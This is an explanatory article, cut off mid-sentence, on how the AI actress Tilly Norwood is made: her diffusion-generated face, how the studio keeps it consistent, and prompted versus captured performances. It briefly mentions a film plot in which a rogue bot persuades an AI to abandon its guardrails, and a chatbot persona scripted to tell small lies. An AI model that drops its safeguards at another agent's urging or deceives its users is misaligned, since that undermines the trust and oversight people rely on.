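# How the AI actress Tilly Norwood is generated and trained

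## Who made Tilly Norwood, and what is known about how

Tilly Norwood is a fictional actress. Generative AI, software that produces new pictures, video, sound or text on request, makes her face, voice and much of her acting. She looks like a woman in her twenties, with dimples, freckles and long dark hair, and has a posh English accent. Particle6, a London production company, created her in 2025 to show the film industry what the technology could do. It has since put her in a comedy sketch, a music video and several live interviews, and is developing a feature film around her, *Misaligned*. Most public information about how she is made comes from interviews, and the studio has not disclosed parts of the method.

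### The studio and its founder

Eline van der Velden, the founder and chief executive of Particle6, is a Dutch actor and producer with a physics degree. The fullest account of her and Norwood is *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 1)* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026), the blog Rick On Theater's reprint of a *New York Times Magazine* profile from 31 May 2026. Van der Velden comes from Curaçao, went to a performing-arts boarding school near London and studied at Imperial College. She then acted in Amsterdam and spent three years in Los Angeles, where she found only small film roles. Her comedy character Miss Holland was more successful, and the BBC later commissioned a Miss Holland series. She started Particle6 with money from the sale of a company in which another job had given her shares.

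Particle6 has a team of more than 30, according to *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* (Considine, 2026) in the trade magazine Televisual. Norwood is only part of its business. Van der Velden told an audience in Zurich in September 2026 that the company had grown eightfold and now works in advertising, film, television and consultancy, according to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*. She also founded Xicoia, which film.at's *KI-Figur Tilly Norwood erhält eigenen Film „Misaligned“* (2026) describes as a studio for AI "talent". Particle6's promotional website for the character, Tilly Norwood, carries both companies' logos.

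### From a conference to a feature film

Van der Velden says the idea dates from a London conference in 2024, where she had gone to promote Particle6's services. Between talks she saw generated video for the first time, including a howling wolf produced on request. She concluded that people in film were far behind the technology companies, and that a character with a name and a face would get their attention. In Zurich she said the alternative had been "writing a boring white paper".

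The main dates since then:

- 6 March 2025: Van der Velden tells her staff the character's name, minutes after asking for one last change to the picture, the freckles.
- July 2025: Particle6 releases *AI Commissioner*, an AI-generated sketch about television executives who make a show with AI. Norwood appears in it as their casting coup. The blogger who reprinted the *Times* profile dates the release to 25 July.
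- September 2025: Van der Velden presents Norwood to the industry in Zurich, and actors and their unions protest.
- March 2026: Norwood performs a song about the protests, "Take the Lead", in a music video.
- 6 July 2026: Particle6 announces *Misaligned*, as Stein (2026), in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’*, reported that day.
- September 2026: Norwood gives a first press conference and returns to Zurich.

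Particle6 says on the character's website that she was created in summer 2025, but according to the *Times* profile, she was finished and named in March. The public first saw her that summer, which probably explains the difference.

In *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama, Norwood plays an AI being whom a rogue bot persuades to abandon her guardrails. The announcement followed months of test scenes in which the studio tested whether she could lead a scripted drama. In July, Considine described the film as "in early development", with the studio still signing up key collaborators. In September, the website listed it as "in development", next to a short film, *Architectrix*. The latest report is from late November, when *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026), a Fortune article, quoted Norwood's live version as saying that she is making the film now. This is weak evidence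 because it comes from a chatbot playing a part, but it is consistent with the earlier reports. The film is unfinished, so any description of its technique is a prediction.

Van der Velden has turned down every offer to put Norwood in a traditional film because she did not create Norwood for that, according to Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With 'Lion King' Director Rob Minkoff*, reported in September that Minkoff will help develop the studio's second feature, *Storm Dogs*, a family film whose heroes are five dogs, with live actors and photorealistic animated characters.

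### Models, weights and prompts

Reporters use "code" and "training" loosely when they write about Norwood, and a good deal of the confusion about her starts there.

In AI, a model is a mathematical function with many stored numbers, often billions, called weights. It uses these weights to compute an output, such as a picture, from an input, such as a typed sentence.

Training sets the weights, w. Software gives the model an example, such as a photograph with its caption, measures the error in the model's output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and lets people use the model.

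A prompt is x, the text, picture or clip that a user supplies to steer the result. Changing the prompt changes the output but not w, so rewriting a prompt many times and keeping the best picture is not training in this sense.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most studios use a base model, which a technology company has already trained. One example is Google's video generator, Veo 3. Particle6 is also a customer of such companies. Van der Velden told Brodesser-Akner that she did not invent the technology and used existing tools that anyone with a credit card can get.

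Edwards reports that Norwood is, in reality, a 15-page prompt, which Van der Velden perfected over thousands of tries. Van der Velden told him that it works equally well on any of the major large language models, which produce text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. If that is right, the character's personality is contained in those 15 pages, and the studio can move it from one company's model to another's. Edwards also writes that Norwood's taste for small deceptions is in her "code", but he quotes Van der Velden as saying it is "written into her prompt". The prompt is x in the notation above, while "code" could suggest to a reader that someone had built the trait into the underlying system. The prompt accounts only for what Norwood says in conversation, and her face and voice need other tools.

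### Three ways of producing her

Brodesser-Akner distinguishes three modes, and most of what people get wrong about Norwood's acting comes from running them together.

| Mode | Where the performance comes from | Example from the *Times* profile |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | AI models, working from a prompt | A one-line instruction to act a chase scene, glancing back and shouting |
| Captured | A human actor, whose performance software transfers to Norwood's figure | Van der Velden acts, and Norwood appears on screen |
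| Interactive | A live system that replies to whoever is talking | Brodesser-Akner's interview with Norwood, by laptop, at a London club |

In the captured mode, Van der Velden calls Norwood her "digital twin", meaning a figure that does her acting for her. Such a figure can have any face, and Norwood does not look like Van der Velden.

The modes differ in how much human performance they require. A captured scene needs an actor for every gesture, whereas nobody performs in the interactive mode once the system is running. We can therefore infer little about one mode from evidence about another. This is a problem because journalists have mostly met Norwood in the interactive mode, and a feature film would presumably rely on the other two.

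### What the July 2026 articles establish

In the week of the *Misaligned* announcement, two publications ran short pieces that tried to explain the technology behind Norwood. Both rely on earlier interviews and reports.

In *I dug into how AI actress Tilly Norwood was trained*, Tom's Guide AI editor Amanda Caswell reports that the studio refuses to release the dataset it used to train Norwood. Caswell does not quote the refusal or describe the request. She also assumes that Norwood has her own training dataset, which is far from certain for a character built on other companies' models. According to Caswell, the studio uses generative tools to set Norwood's look, and human directors then prompt, refine and edit her movements, often mixing live-action footage with AI reconstructions of it. This matches the generative and captured modes in the *Times* profile.

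The details are less certain. Caswell writes that the studio has a crew of over 30 film and television creatives who work with AI specialists, but Considine's report, published a few days earlier, counts the technologists among the 30. Caswell also repeats that it took over 2,000 iterations to "teach" the AI to act. Cerrullo (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*, a CBS News report, had said much the same on the day of the announcement. In the *Times* profile, however, that figure counts attempts at a picture of her, so its meaning changed somewhere between the studio and the news reports.

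IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026), published in its Think newsletter on 10 July, describes Norwood as "an ensemble cast of systems" and says Particle6 has not disclosed its tools for *Misaligned*. The description is IBM's interpretation of the *Times* profile, which names separate products for her voice, her conversation and her live appearance, so it is not independent evidence. IBM also says the July 2025 sketch reportedly used ten pieces of AI software.

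IBM also thinks the film will "likely" combine generated scenes with captured ones, which is a sensible guess. Particle6 calls the production "hybrid", but in Considine's account the word refers to the staff, traditional film professionals working alongside AI specialists, so it doesn't confirm the guess. IBM points out that different systems may produce different shots, yet Tilly must look like the same woman throughout a film of 90 minutes or more. The studio will probably also need a record of which model made which shot.

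### How far to trust each kind of source

This account relies first on Particle6's own statements, because nobody else has seen the whole process. The company sells AI production, and its statements serve more than one purpose. Van der Velden stresses to the film trade that good results take "substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". When she was defending herself against hostility in the *Times*, she stressed that she had only used tools available to everyone. These claims can both be true, but a specific statement, such as a page count or the name of a product, deserves more weight than a general one about craft because it is easier to disprove.

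Reporters have also watched the system run. Brodesser-Akner saw Norwood's head swell and shrink for a second after each question, followed by a long pause before the answer. Edwards met her at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, where she described his pink shirt and worked out which event he was at, apparently from a logo behind him. She also told him she did "a very good read of a person in their grave". In *Tilly Norwood*, Ζώταλη (2026) reported for HuffPost Greece that at Norwood's first press conference she easily handled questions in French, Italian and German, and refused when someone asked her to improvise. The faults are the most persuasive part of these accounts. No publicist would script them, so they are good evidence that the live version composes its replies on the spot. The reporters did rely on the studio for some details, such as Van der Velden's assurance to Edwards that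 nobody had told Norwood the location beforehand.

A note printed with the *Times* profile is the closest thing to an outside account of how Norwood's images are made. To illustrate the article, the magazine prompted ChatGPT for images of a young woman, and Particle6 then adjusted them until they looked like Norwood. The note doesn't explain how the studio did that. The blog's version of the profile itself is well supported. The newsletter NextDraft's *Lifestyles of the Glitch and Famous* quoted the original when it came out, and the wording matches. The blogger's additions, which are in square brackets, are less authoritative.

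Inference from how such tools usually work is the least reliable source, though some inferences are much stronger than others. It is among the safest inferences that a video model learned from a large amount of footage, since all such models do. Which models Particle6 will use for a film still in development can only be guessed, and the tools change so fast that the studio itself may not have decided.

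## Her face: how it was chosen and how it stays the same

Norwood's face came out of a long typed exchange between Van der Velden and ChatGPT. Van der Velden opened it with "We're going to make the most famous actress together", Brodesser-Akner (2026) reports in the *Times* profile originally headlined *Scene Stealer*. She wanted a woman who would appeal to people all over the world, and she asked for symmetrical features, radiant skin, "captivating green eyes" and long hair. She told Fleur de Jong of Masters Magazine (2026) that she had also wondered whether the character should be half robot.

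### The search

The first pictures were bad. One looked like anime and another like a character from a fantasy video game. Van der Velden got a picture she liked with the prompt "A pretty woman, dark hair, brown eyes, smiling, semitransparent dress". She then asked for a healthy physique, "fit as perceived across several cultures", and for pores like those of real skin. The character did not keep the green eyes. Newswav, a news site, later described her as white, brunette and brown-eyed.

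Each round brought new faults. Some pictures were pixelated and others airbrushed. One figure had six fingers on one hand, and the model also produced a woman with three legs and a head growing out of another head. Many looked like Kim Kardashian, one like the video-game heroine Lara Croft, and one like a cross between the two. Van der Velden also rejected faces that suggested any single ethnic group too strongly, because she wanted a mixture of the peoples who have settled in England.

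Most of the pictures were, in Brodesser-Akner's words, "too porny", with women half-dressed or posed on beds. The prompt that Van der Velden was refining had asked for a see-through dress, which is a simpler explanation for at least some of them than the training data. Brodesser-Akner suspects that image models were trained on a great deal of pornography, and that may be part of the reason.

Van der Velden said at the Content London conference that many versions of the face were "too beautiful" or lacked a girl-next-door quality, according to the entertainment site PrimeTimer. She told de Jong that the early Tilly was too perfect and that she added visible imperfections. Her last request, for freckles, fits that pattern. The trade magazine Broadcast reported in July 2025, in *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood ‘to be the next Scarlett Johansson’*, that the prompts aimed for a face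 that would appeal to the right demographics.

Van der Velden and her team eventually concluded that simple prompts worked best. The way an image model draws a face may explain this, and it also explains why getting the same woman twice was so hard.

### How an image model draws a face

In early 2025 nearly all the leading image generators were diffusion models. Their training starts with a captioned picture, say a photograph of a smiling woman with dark hair. To the software, the picture is a long list of numbers, z₀. (Many models compress the picture first and decompress the result at the end, which saves computing time and doesn't affect the explanation.) The training software mixes the picture with random noise, ε:

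zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The step number t sets aₜ, which falls from almost 1 (a nearly clean picture) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). At aₜ = 0.25, for example, the formula multiplies the picture by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87, so a person would see a faint shape behind static.

The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption x, and it estimates the noise. Call its estimate n(zₜ, t, x; w), where w stands for the weights. Training adjusts w to make the following error, the denoising loss, as small as possible:

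L(w) = average of ‖ε − n(zₜ, t, x; w)‖²

The average runs over all the pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise. The network can separate noise from skin only if its weights reflect how skin, eyes and mouths usually look. It therefore learns the general features of faces by learning to predict the noise, even though the formula doesn't refer to faces.

To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise rather than a photograph. The network estimates the noise and the software removes part of it, often repeating this for 20 to 50 steps. Early steps settle the pose and the broad shape of the head, and later ones add details such as eyelashes and pores. The network's weights don't change during this process. Different starting noise produces a different woman, even with the same prompt.

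The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder, a separate trained network, turns the words into numbers that the image network uses when it estimates the noise. Most systems then exaggerate the effect of the words with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the software deletes the caption from a small share of the examples, so that the network also learns to estimate noise with no prompt at all, written ∅. When it draws, it makes both estimates and combines them:

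guided estimate = n(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [n(zₜ, t, x) − n(zₜ, t, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and s sets how far to exaggerate it. Suppose that for one number in the picture the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 1 the result is 0.30, the same as the prompted estimate. At s = 7.5, a common setting for the open model Stable Diffusion, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Raising s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but pictures vary less between attempts, and at high settings skin tends to look glossy. Strong guidance could explain the airbrushed and too-beautiful Tillys, but Particle6 has never published its settings.

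This also suggests why simple prompts did well. Many captions mention dark hair, so those words have a clear effect on the picture, but very few describe looking fit across several cultures. Long prompts also contain more attributes, and models of that period often dropped some or attached them to the wrong thing. However, when ChatGPT drew pictures in early 2025, it first rewrote short requests into longer ones. If Van der Velden was using it that way, the image model received longer versions of her simple prompts.

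### Van der Velden's own description

Van der Velden explained the process to Priestley in *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, an interview for the trade magazine TVBEurope. She said that the tools use billions of pieces of data, and that the network "learns how a female face is shaped, and then it de-noises".

Her summary is fair, since it correctly puts learning before denoising and says that the network picks up the general shape of a face. She is less accurate when she adds that it "goes down more and more pixels to get to a higher grain". An ordinary diffusion model keeps the same number of pixels throughout and only adds detail. Adding pixels is usually a separate process called upscaling, although some systems build a picture in stages of increasing resolution. She may be merging the two because her team did both. In a Hollywood Reporter interview, quoted in Celebitchy's *Creator of AI ‘actor’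 Tilly Norwood*, she recalls, "We would up res, we changed the skin, we changed the freckles".

In the same interview she speaks of placing pixels "in a probabilistic position on a blank canvas". This is slightly wrong, because the canvas is full of noise and the pixels stay in place while their colours change. More seriously, both accounts leave out guidance and the text encoder, which connect the words she typed to the face she got.

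She also tells Priestley that Norwood's images have copyright protection because of the human effort in "that process". People write the prompts, reject pictures and retouch the ones they keep, while the denoising in between takes seconds and needs no human effort. The figure of 2,000 attempts is the closest measure of the human work.

### What the 2,000 attempts were

Van der Velden has often repeated the figure of about 2,000, nearly always in reference to pictures. On stage at Web Summit in 2025, she said the team "went through about 2,000 photos in order to find the right Tilly", according to The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator*. In the Hollywood Reporter interview, she said about 2,000 iterations, including the changes to skin, freckles and hair, led to "one image". Brodesser-Akner counts about 2,000 tries with various prompts. Priestley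 gives the number as almost 2,000, and de Jong as more than 2,000.

All of these figures come from one witness, and nobody has published a log, so the exact number deserves little weight. It is much clearer that she was counting still pictures, and that those attempts ended months before Norwood appeared in her first sketch. Tom's Guide, and the CBS News report before it, were therefore wrong to say that the iterations served to "teach" the AI to act. The attempts did not train the image model either. Particle6 did redo lines of dialogue for the sketch until they sounded right, but it has not said how many times. The thousands of tries that Edwards mentions are separate, and went into the prompt for Norwood's conversation.

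Priestley adds that the number was high partly because AI tools were less consistent at the time. If so, some of the 2,000 may have been attempts to recreate a woman the team had already seen.

In information theory, choosing one of N options supplies at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. By this rough measure, picking one picture out of 2,000 contributes at most about 11 bits to the face, since log₂ 2,000 is 10.97.

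The prompts add more. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so the "pretty woman" prompt, at about 70 characters, carries something like 70 bits. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up about 25 million bits uncompressed, and perhaps a million or two as an ordinary compressed file, so the model supplied almost all of the information.

Van der Velden kept a version, changed it and judged the result, rather than picking one from all 2,000 pictures at once, as the 11-bit limit assumes. Each decision to keep or reject could add at most one bit, so the limit for the whole search is closer to 2,000 bits. Just 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, so she could steer the result a good deal. But the model generated every face she chose from, and it filled in whatever she never specified, such as the line of the jaw or the distance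 between the eyes.

### Which model drew her

Much of the software that Broadcast listed for the July 2025 sketch can't have been used to make Norwood's original face, because it was released after the face was finished on 6 March 2025. The list names Google's Imagen 4 for still pictures of characters, and Runway and Flux for variations on them.

| Tool | Released | Available for the original face? |
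|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT's earlier image model | October 2023 | Yes |
| FLUX.1, the first Flux model | August 2024 | Yes |
| ChatGPT's newer built-in image generator | 25 March 2025 | No |
| Runway Gen-4 | 31 March 2025 | No |
| Imagen 4 and Veo 3 | 20 May 2025 | No |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits a picture on instruction | 29 May 2025 | No |

No published account names the model that drew the original face. DALL-E 3 is the obvious candidate, because Brodesser-Akner describes Van der Velden typing into ChatGPT and getting pictures back. But the half-dressed women make this doubtful, since OpenAI's filters blocked most sexual imagery from DALL-E 3. Van der Velden could have used ChatGPT to write prompts and pasted them into another generator, such as Midjourney or Flux.

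The dates also help explain why she found consistency so difficult. Three of the tools in the table that can carry a character from one picture to the next came out within three months of the day she settled on the face: ChatGPT's newer generator, Runway Gen-4 and FLUX.1 Kontext. By July she was telling Broadcast that consistency had been a problem "even just a few months ago" and that "with characters you can just take them from photographs".

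### Carrying one face into new pictures

The search produced a single image, but an AI actress needs thousands. Van der Velden told The Ankler that once the team had found the right photo, the next thought was "now let's recreate her".

A portrait does not determine her profile, the back of her head, her teeth in a wide laugh or the way her face creases in anger. Running the same prompt again produces a different woman, because the generator starts from new random noise. Reusing the old noise reproduces the old picture, but changing the prompt to move her to a beach can change her face as well. Studios have three main ways to keep a character's face the same.

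The simplest way to keep the face the same is to give the model the chosen portrait as a reference image along with the text prompt. Adobe's tutorial *Consistent character generation* has the user load one picture of the character and then change only the scene or pose prompt for each new shot. How well this works depends on how the model uses the picture. *Unified Face Models*, a tool maker's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contrasts two recent models. FLUX.2 klein turns reference pictures into tokens, small packets of numbers, that it can use at every denoising step, so it needs no extra training. Krea 2 uses a picture only to set the starting point, which denoising then erases.

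Studios can also make variations of a picture they have accepted. The software adds a moderate amount of noise to the portrait and then denoises it with a new prompt. The more noise it adds, the more the picture changes, from details up to a different person's face. For a small change such as freckles, the user can mark one area and have the model redraw only that. The studio then adds the good variations to its references until it has the character from every angle.

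The third way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights using pictures of one character. In 2022, Google researchers showed with a method called DreamBooth that three to five pictures can be enough. Many studios now use a less compute-intensive technique called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a grid W, the fine-tuned layer uses W + BA, where B and A are thin grids. A 3,072 by 3,072 grid has about 9.4 million weights. If B is 3,072 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,072, together they have 98,304, or about 1% as many. According to the same Hugging Face page, a LoRA is the only way to give Krea 2 a lasting identity.

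Fine-tuning is awkwardly circular for an invented character. Nobody can photograph Norwood, so the training pictures would have to be generated variations of her face, and the model would learn any mistakes in them too.

### How well a face holds

Researchers usually test identity with a face-recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers. They compare two lists, p and q, by cosine similarity:

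similarity = (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

A score of 1 means that the network detects no difference between the two faces, and unrelated people score close to 0. Small losses add up when a studio makes each picture from the previous one. For example, if each new picture scored 0.95 against the one before it and the errors were unrelated, similarity to the original would fall to about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) after ten pictures and 0.36 after twenty. Making each picture from the original portrait avoids most of this drift.

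A high score can also be misleading. A model that copies the reference face into every picture, with the same smile at the same angle, will score close to 1 but be useless for drama. The score tends to fall when the head turns or the expression changes, partly because the recognition network is less accurate in those cases. A studio therefore also needs people to check the shots.

Video makes this harder. A still image can set the first frame of a clip, but if the character turns away and back, the model has to reconstruct her face. IBM discusses keeping Norwood the same for 90 minutes. At five seconds a shot, a film of that length has 1,080 shots. Even if her face stayed the same in 99% of them, the studio would have to find and redo about 11.

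### What Particle6 has confirmed

Of the possible ways to keep her face the same, generating variations has the best support. Broadcast lists Runway and Flux for "Character variations/copies", and Veo 3 and another video model, Seedance, for making clips from still frames. The list covers the whole sketch, which at one point had almost 20 characters, so it does not tie any one tool to Norwood. Imagen 4, for instance, works mainly from text and may have generated only the other characters.

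Van der Velden has come close to confirming that Particle6 uses reference images of Tilly. She told Priestley that someone could upload a picture of Tilly to Veo 3 and use it as a reference, but she was warning outsiders that the picture is copyrighted. Her remark about taking characters from photographs was about the technology in general. Still, copying a character with tools like these normally involves giving them a picture of the character, so it would be surprising if Particle6 did not do this.

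Particle6 can evidently apply Norwood's appearance to a picture that began as somebody else. The studio adjusted pictures for the *Times Magazine*, and one of the prompts behind them asked for a woman in "three‑quarter rear view" with her legs crossed at the ankle. It could have made the adjustments with a reference image, a fine-tuned model or a good retoucher.

Particle6 has not confirmed that it fine-tuned a model on images of Norwood. Van der Velden told de Jong that "we are still fine-tuning her", but she was talking about making the character seem more real, so she probably meant the word in its everyday sense. Priestley reports that she stressed that Norwood "has not been trained on any proprietary data". Taken literally, that would rule out fine-tuning on the studio's own pictures of her, but van der Velden was answering worries about other people's likenesses and may not have had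 this in mind.

The companies' job adverts, all undated, weakly support the same conclusion. Particle6's *Graduate Position* lists "Model Tuning" among the duties, but describes it as designing prompts, testing outputs and refining the models' performance. Xicoia's *Full Stack Engineer*, for a post working on Norwood herself, includes connecting outside AI platforms but doesn't mention training a model of her. On the other side, Particle6's *AI Video Editor* lists experience with ComfyUI, an open-source program that many people use to run LoRAs, though ComfyUI has plenty of other uses and the advert doesn't mention Norwood. A single technician can train a LoRA in a few hours, so the studio could have one of her without advertising for someone to make it.

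## Her performances: directed by prompt or acted by a human

Van der Velden told Priestley that there are "two ways of bringing performance to an AI character", prompting and performance capture, and that she uses both for Norwood. For performance capture, she acts the scene herself.

A prompt leaves details of the performance to the video model, whereas an actor decides them by playing the scene. The one-line chase prompt that Brodesser-Akner gives doesn't specify which shoulder Norwood looks over, how often she looks, or whether she turns before or during the shout. The model fills in these details differently each time it starts from new noise.

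| | Prompted | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mostly the model within a clip, and the editor between clips | The actor, then the editor |
| Expression | The prompt names an emotion and the model supplies a face for it | The actor, minus whatever the software fails to pick up |
| Movement | The prompt names an action and the model supplies the path of each limb | The actor, rescaled to Norwood's proportions |
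| Fixing a bad take | Reword the prompt, or generate again | Act it again |

A four-second shot at 24 frames a second has 96 frames. Captured footage gives the model a picture of the actor for each one, while a prompt gives it a sentence or two for the whole shot.

### "AI Commissioner" from script to screen

Particle6 almost certainly made *AI Commissioner*, its two-minute sketch of July 2025, from prompts alone, since the company says it adopted performance capture later. Broadcast magazine listed the software used and what each tool did, in more detail than is available for any other Norwood production. It counts ten pieces of AI software, but one entry covers two products, Runway and Flux, and another is Premiere Pro, a conventional editing program.

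Van der Velden started with ChatGPT, which she calls "sort of a writing partner". She briefed it on the topics, the audience and what people in television find funny about their business. She accepted or changed its ideas, as an executive producer would with a human writer's ideas. Other people read the drafts, and she kept revising. She then divided the lines among the characters and wrote prompts for how each should speak.

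For the remaining work, the studio probably started with Imagen 4's stills of the characters, then used Runway and Flux to vary the characters and settings, though the list doesn't give the order. A still of an executive in an office sets the face, clothes and lighting before anything moves, which prevents many possible errors in the video.

The studio made the clips with two video models, Google's Veo 3 and ByteDance's Seedance. It used Veo 3 both to generate people from text alone and to animate frames it already had. Veo 3 produces sound along with the picture, so one generation can yield the voice, lip movements and expression together. The studio used Seedance to animate stills.

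The studio used ElevenLabs to copy and repair voices, and Adobe Podcast to clean up the sound. It cut the clips together and adjusted their colours in Premiere Pro. Finally, it raised the resolution with two Topaz programs, Bloom for stills and Video AI for footage. Upscalers like these add fine detail that was not in the original, such as strands of hair, so they can slightly alter a face.

Van der Velden estimated that the sketch took her about a month, or roughly four seconds of finished film a day. It may have taken that long partly because she could keep rewriting the script during the edit and generate clips again. On an ordinary shoot, a new line means bringing back the actor and the crew. She also told Broadcast that AI cuts three days of filming to one day and three months of script work to one month. These estimates come from a producer who sells such savings to clients, and nobody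 has published a comparison.

### How a still picture becomes a clip

Google has published little about how Veo 3 works. Alibaba's open model, Wan, also generates video, and *Wan-Animate* (Cheng, Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it animates a picture. Wan is a diffusion model like those that generate faces, but it removes noise from all the frames of a clip together. A separate network first compresses the clip into blocks of numbers. The first frame gets its own block and each later block covers four frames, so 77 frames become 20 blocks.

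To animate a still, the software gives the main network two extra inputs:

c = (picture, 0, 0, …, 0)

m = (1, 0, 0, …, 0)

The list c holds the compressed picture in first place and zeros after it. The list m, called a mask, has a 1 where the network should keep what it is given and a 0 where it should generate something new. At each step the network then estimates the noise as

n(zₜ, c, m, t, x; w)

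where zₜ is now the whole noisy clip, and t, x and w are the step number, the prompt and the weights, as before. (Wan's network predicts a closely related quantity rather than the noise itself, but the principle is the same.)

In training, the developer gives the network the first frame of each real clip and adjusts the network's weights to improve its estimate of the rest. The weights come to reflect how such pictures usually continue. For example, a woman with a raised hand usually waves. When Norwood waves in the sketch, the network has generated a likely continuation of a picture of her, given the words in the prompt, and nobody performed the wave for that shot. This is probably also why prompted acting so often looks competent and ordinary, since a memorable performance often depends on something less expected than the usual continuations that training favours.

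The network cuts the blocks into tokens and keeps the clip consistent through attention, a calculation that compares every token with every other. This lets a sleeve near the end match the sleeve at the start. In Wan, 77 frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels become about 72,000 tokens, which require more than five billion comparisons in each layer of the network. Doubling the clip's length quadruples that number, which is a major reason video models make short clips. Veo 3's clips lasted eight seconds at most in July 2025, so a two-minute sketch needed at least 15 of them, and many more with normal cutting between speakers.

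### Correcting a performance in words

Van der Velden's example of directing by prompt is a line in which the sketch's narrator asks whether Norwood can cry on Graham Norton's BBC chat show. The first version put the emphasis in the wrong place, and Van der Velden wanted the voice to sound more doubtful. She fixed it by looking for better words for the emotion and generating the line again. She told Broadcast that the process is "like instructing an actor really."

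The comparison fairly describes her side of the work, but the results are less alike. An actor can move one stress and keep the rest of the reading, while a model that starts from new noise produces a new reading, which may correct the stress but lose a good pause. Particle6 could have avoided this by repairing only the sound. The entry for ElevenLabs mentions voice "fixes", but Broadcast doesn't report which tool solved the problem. The example also concerns the narrator, and no comparable account exists for Norwood herself, who talks, waves and cries in the sketch.

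Van der Velden says that prompting depends on luck. "You might get lucky and get a good performance," she told Priestley. If one take in five were good enough, the chance of getting at least one good take in four would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. For a scene of ten shots, with four tries at each, the chance of getting a good take of every shot would be 0.59¹⁰, about half a percent. The studio could keep generating takes until it had a good one of each shot, which would require 50 on average. But someone would have to watch and judge all 50, and the chosen ten would also have to look like one continuous performance.

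In *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 2)*, Brodesser-Akner (2026) describes asking for a break-up scene and getting four versions within four seconds. She found most of them passable but none great. Overall, she called Norwood's acting "wobbly", although she thought AI acting had improved enormously in a year. She could imagine Norwood in a streaming series that people half-watch.

Four seconds is surprisingly fast. According to *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), high-quality video diffusion normally takes tens of denoising steps and runs far slower than real time. Unless the clips were very short or the figure is approximate, Particle6 was probably using a quick, reduced model for the demonstration. If so, the test is better evidence about first drafts than about what the studio could achieve in an afternoon. Brodesser-Akner doesn't name the tool. She also uses the term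 "generative mode" for a recorded video interview with Norwood that was interactive by her definitions, so it isn't certain which system she was directing.

### Acting her: "Take the Lead" and the unreleased scenes

Van der Velden explained capture by telling Priestley to "think Avatar". The actors in that film also played characters who looked nothing like them, but they wore small head-mounted cameras and suits with markers. According to Brodesser-Akner, Particle6 uses no sensors or green screen and just films a person acting. This is usually called markerless capture.

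Particle6 publicly introduced the use of a human actor for Norwood's performances with "Take the Lead", a four-minute music video released on 10 March 2026. Van der Velden acted out Norwood's performance, according to Particle6's press release, *AI SUPERSTAR TILLY NORWOOD DROPS DEBUT MUSICAL COMEDY VIDEO* (2026). The day after the premiere, Particle6 posted a split-screen clip on Instagram of Norwood singing in the top half and Van der Velden acting in the bottom half. Both punch with a tight fist on the word "fake". The clip is good evidence that Van der Velden acted out the moments it shows.

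It covers only an excerpt of the video, however. According to Particle6's project page, Norwood also performs at a stadium, appears on talk shows and rides an inflatable flamingo through the clouds. Van der Velden didn't need to visit any of these places, because AI tools could add them around her. Particle6 describes Van der Velden's acting as the basis of the on-screen performance, with "AI post-production layered on top", but hasn't said whether she acted every shot. She told Priestley that the studio uses "a hybrid" of prompting and capture for Norwood, so prompts may have produced some of the shots.

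A music video is also a fairly easy test of capture. The music generator Suno made the song, and Van der Velden was presumably miming to the finished track, as singers in music videos usually do. If so, the song set most of the timing, which she would have to set herself in dialogue.

In its press release, Particle6 counts performance capture among techniques "only available this year". That is wrong for markerless capture in general, since Cheng and colleagues published their system in September 2025 and compared it with Act-Two, a commercial Runway product that did the same thing. TheWrap, which interviewed Van der Velden in March 2026, described the capability as a few months old. The technique may well have been new to Particle6, or have only just become good enough for its purposes.

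A director whose films have earned at least $250 million, and who spoke to Brodesser-Akner anonymously, had read about Norwood and asked to experiment with her. The director worked with Van der Velden's team to develop a pilot for a workplace drama whose characters can see the things they imagine in front of them, then flew to London to direct several scenes. Particle6 created two more AI actors for the pilot and hired a director of photography, a costume designer and a composer. Van der Velden played Norwood through capture.

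The director thought Van der Velden was quite a good actor and good at taking notes, which shows how closely this kind of work resembles an ordinary rehearsal. The compliment is weaker evidence about what reached the screen, because the scenes are unreleased and Brodesser-Akner never saw them. They were probably part of the months of test scenes that preceded the announcement of *Misaligned*, since Considine also mentions Hollywood directors, costume designers and composers in connection with those tests.

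### How software moves a performance to another body

Particle6 has not disclosed its capture tool. The press release mentions only "readily available AI tools" and a proprietary creative process. Wan-Animate, which Cheng and colleagues built, is a useful guide because its method is public, but there is no evidence that Particle6 uses it.

The user supplies two things, a picture of the character and a video of the actor. The software first finds the actor's joints in every frame and draws them as a stick figure. Since the actor and the character have different proportions, it then adjusts each limb:

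new joint = new parent joint + r × (old joint − old parent joint)

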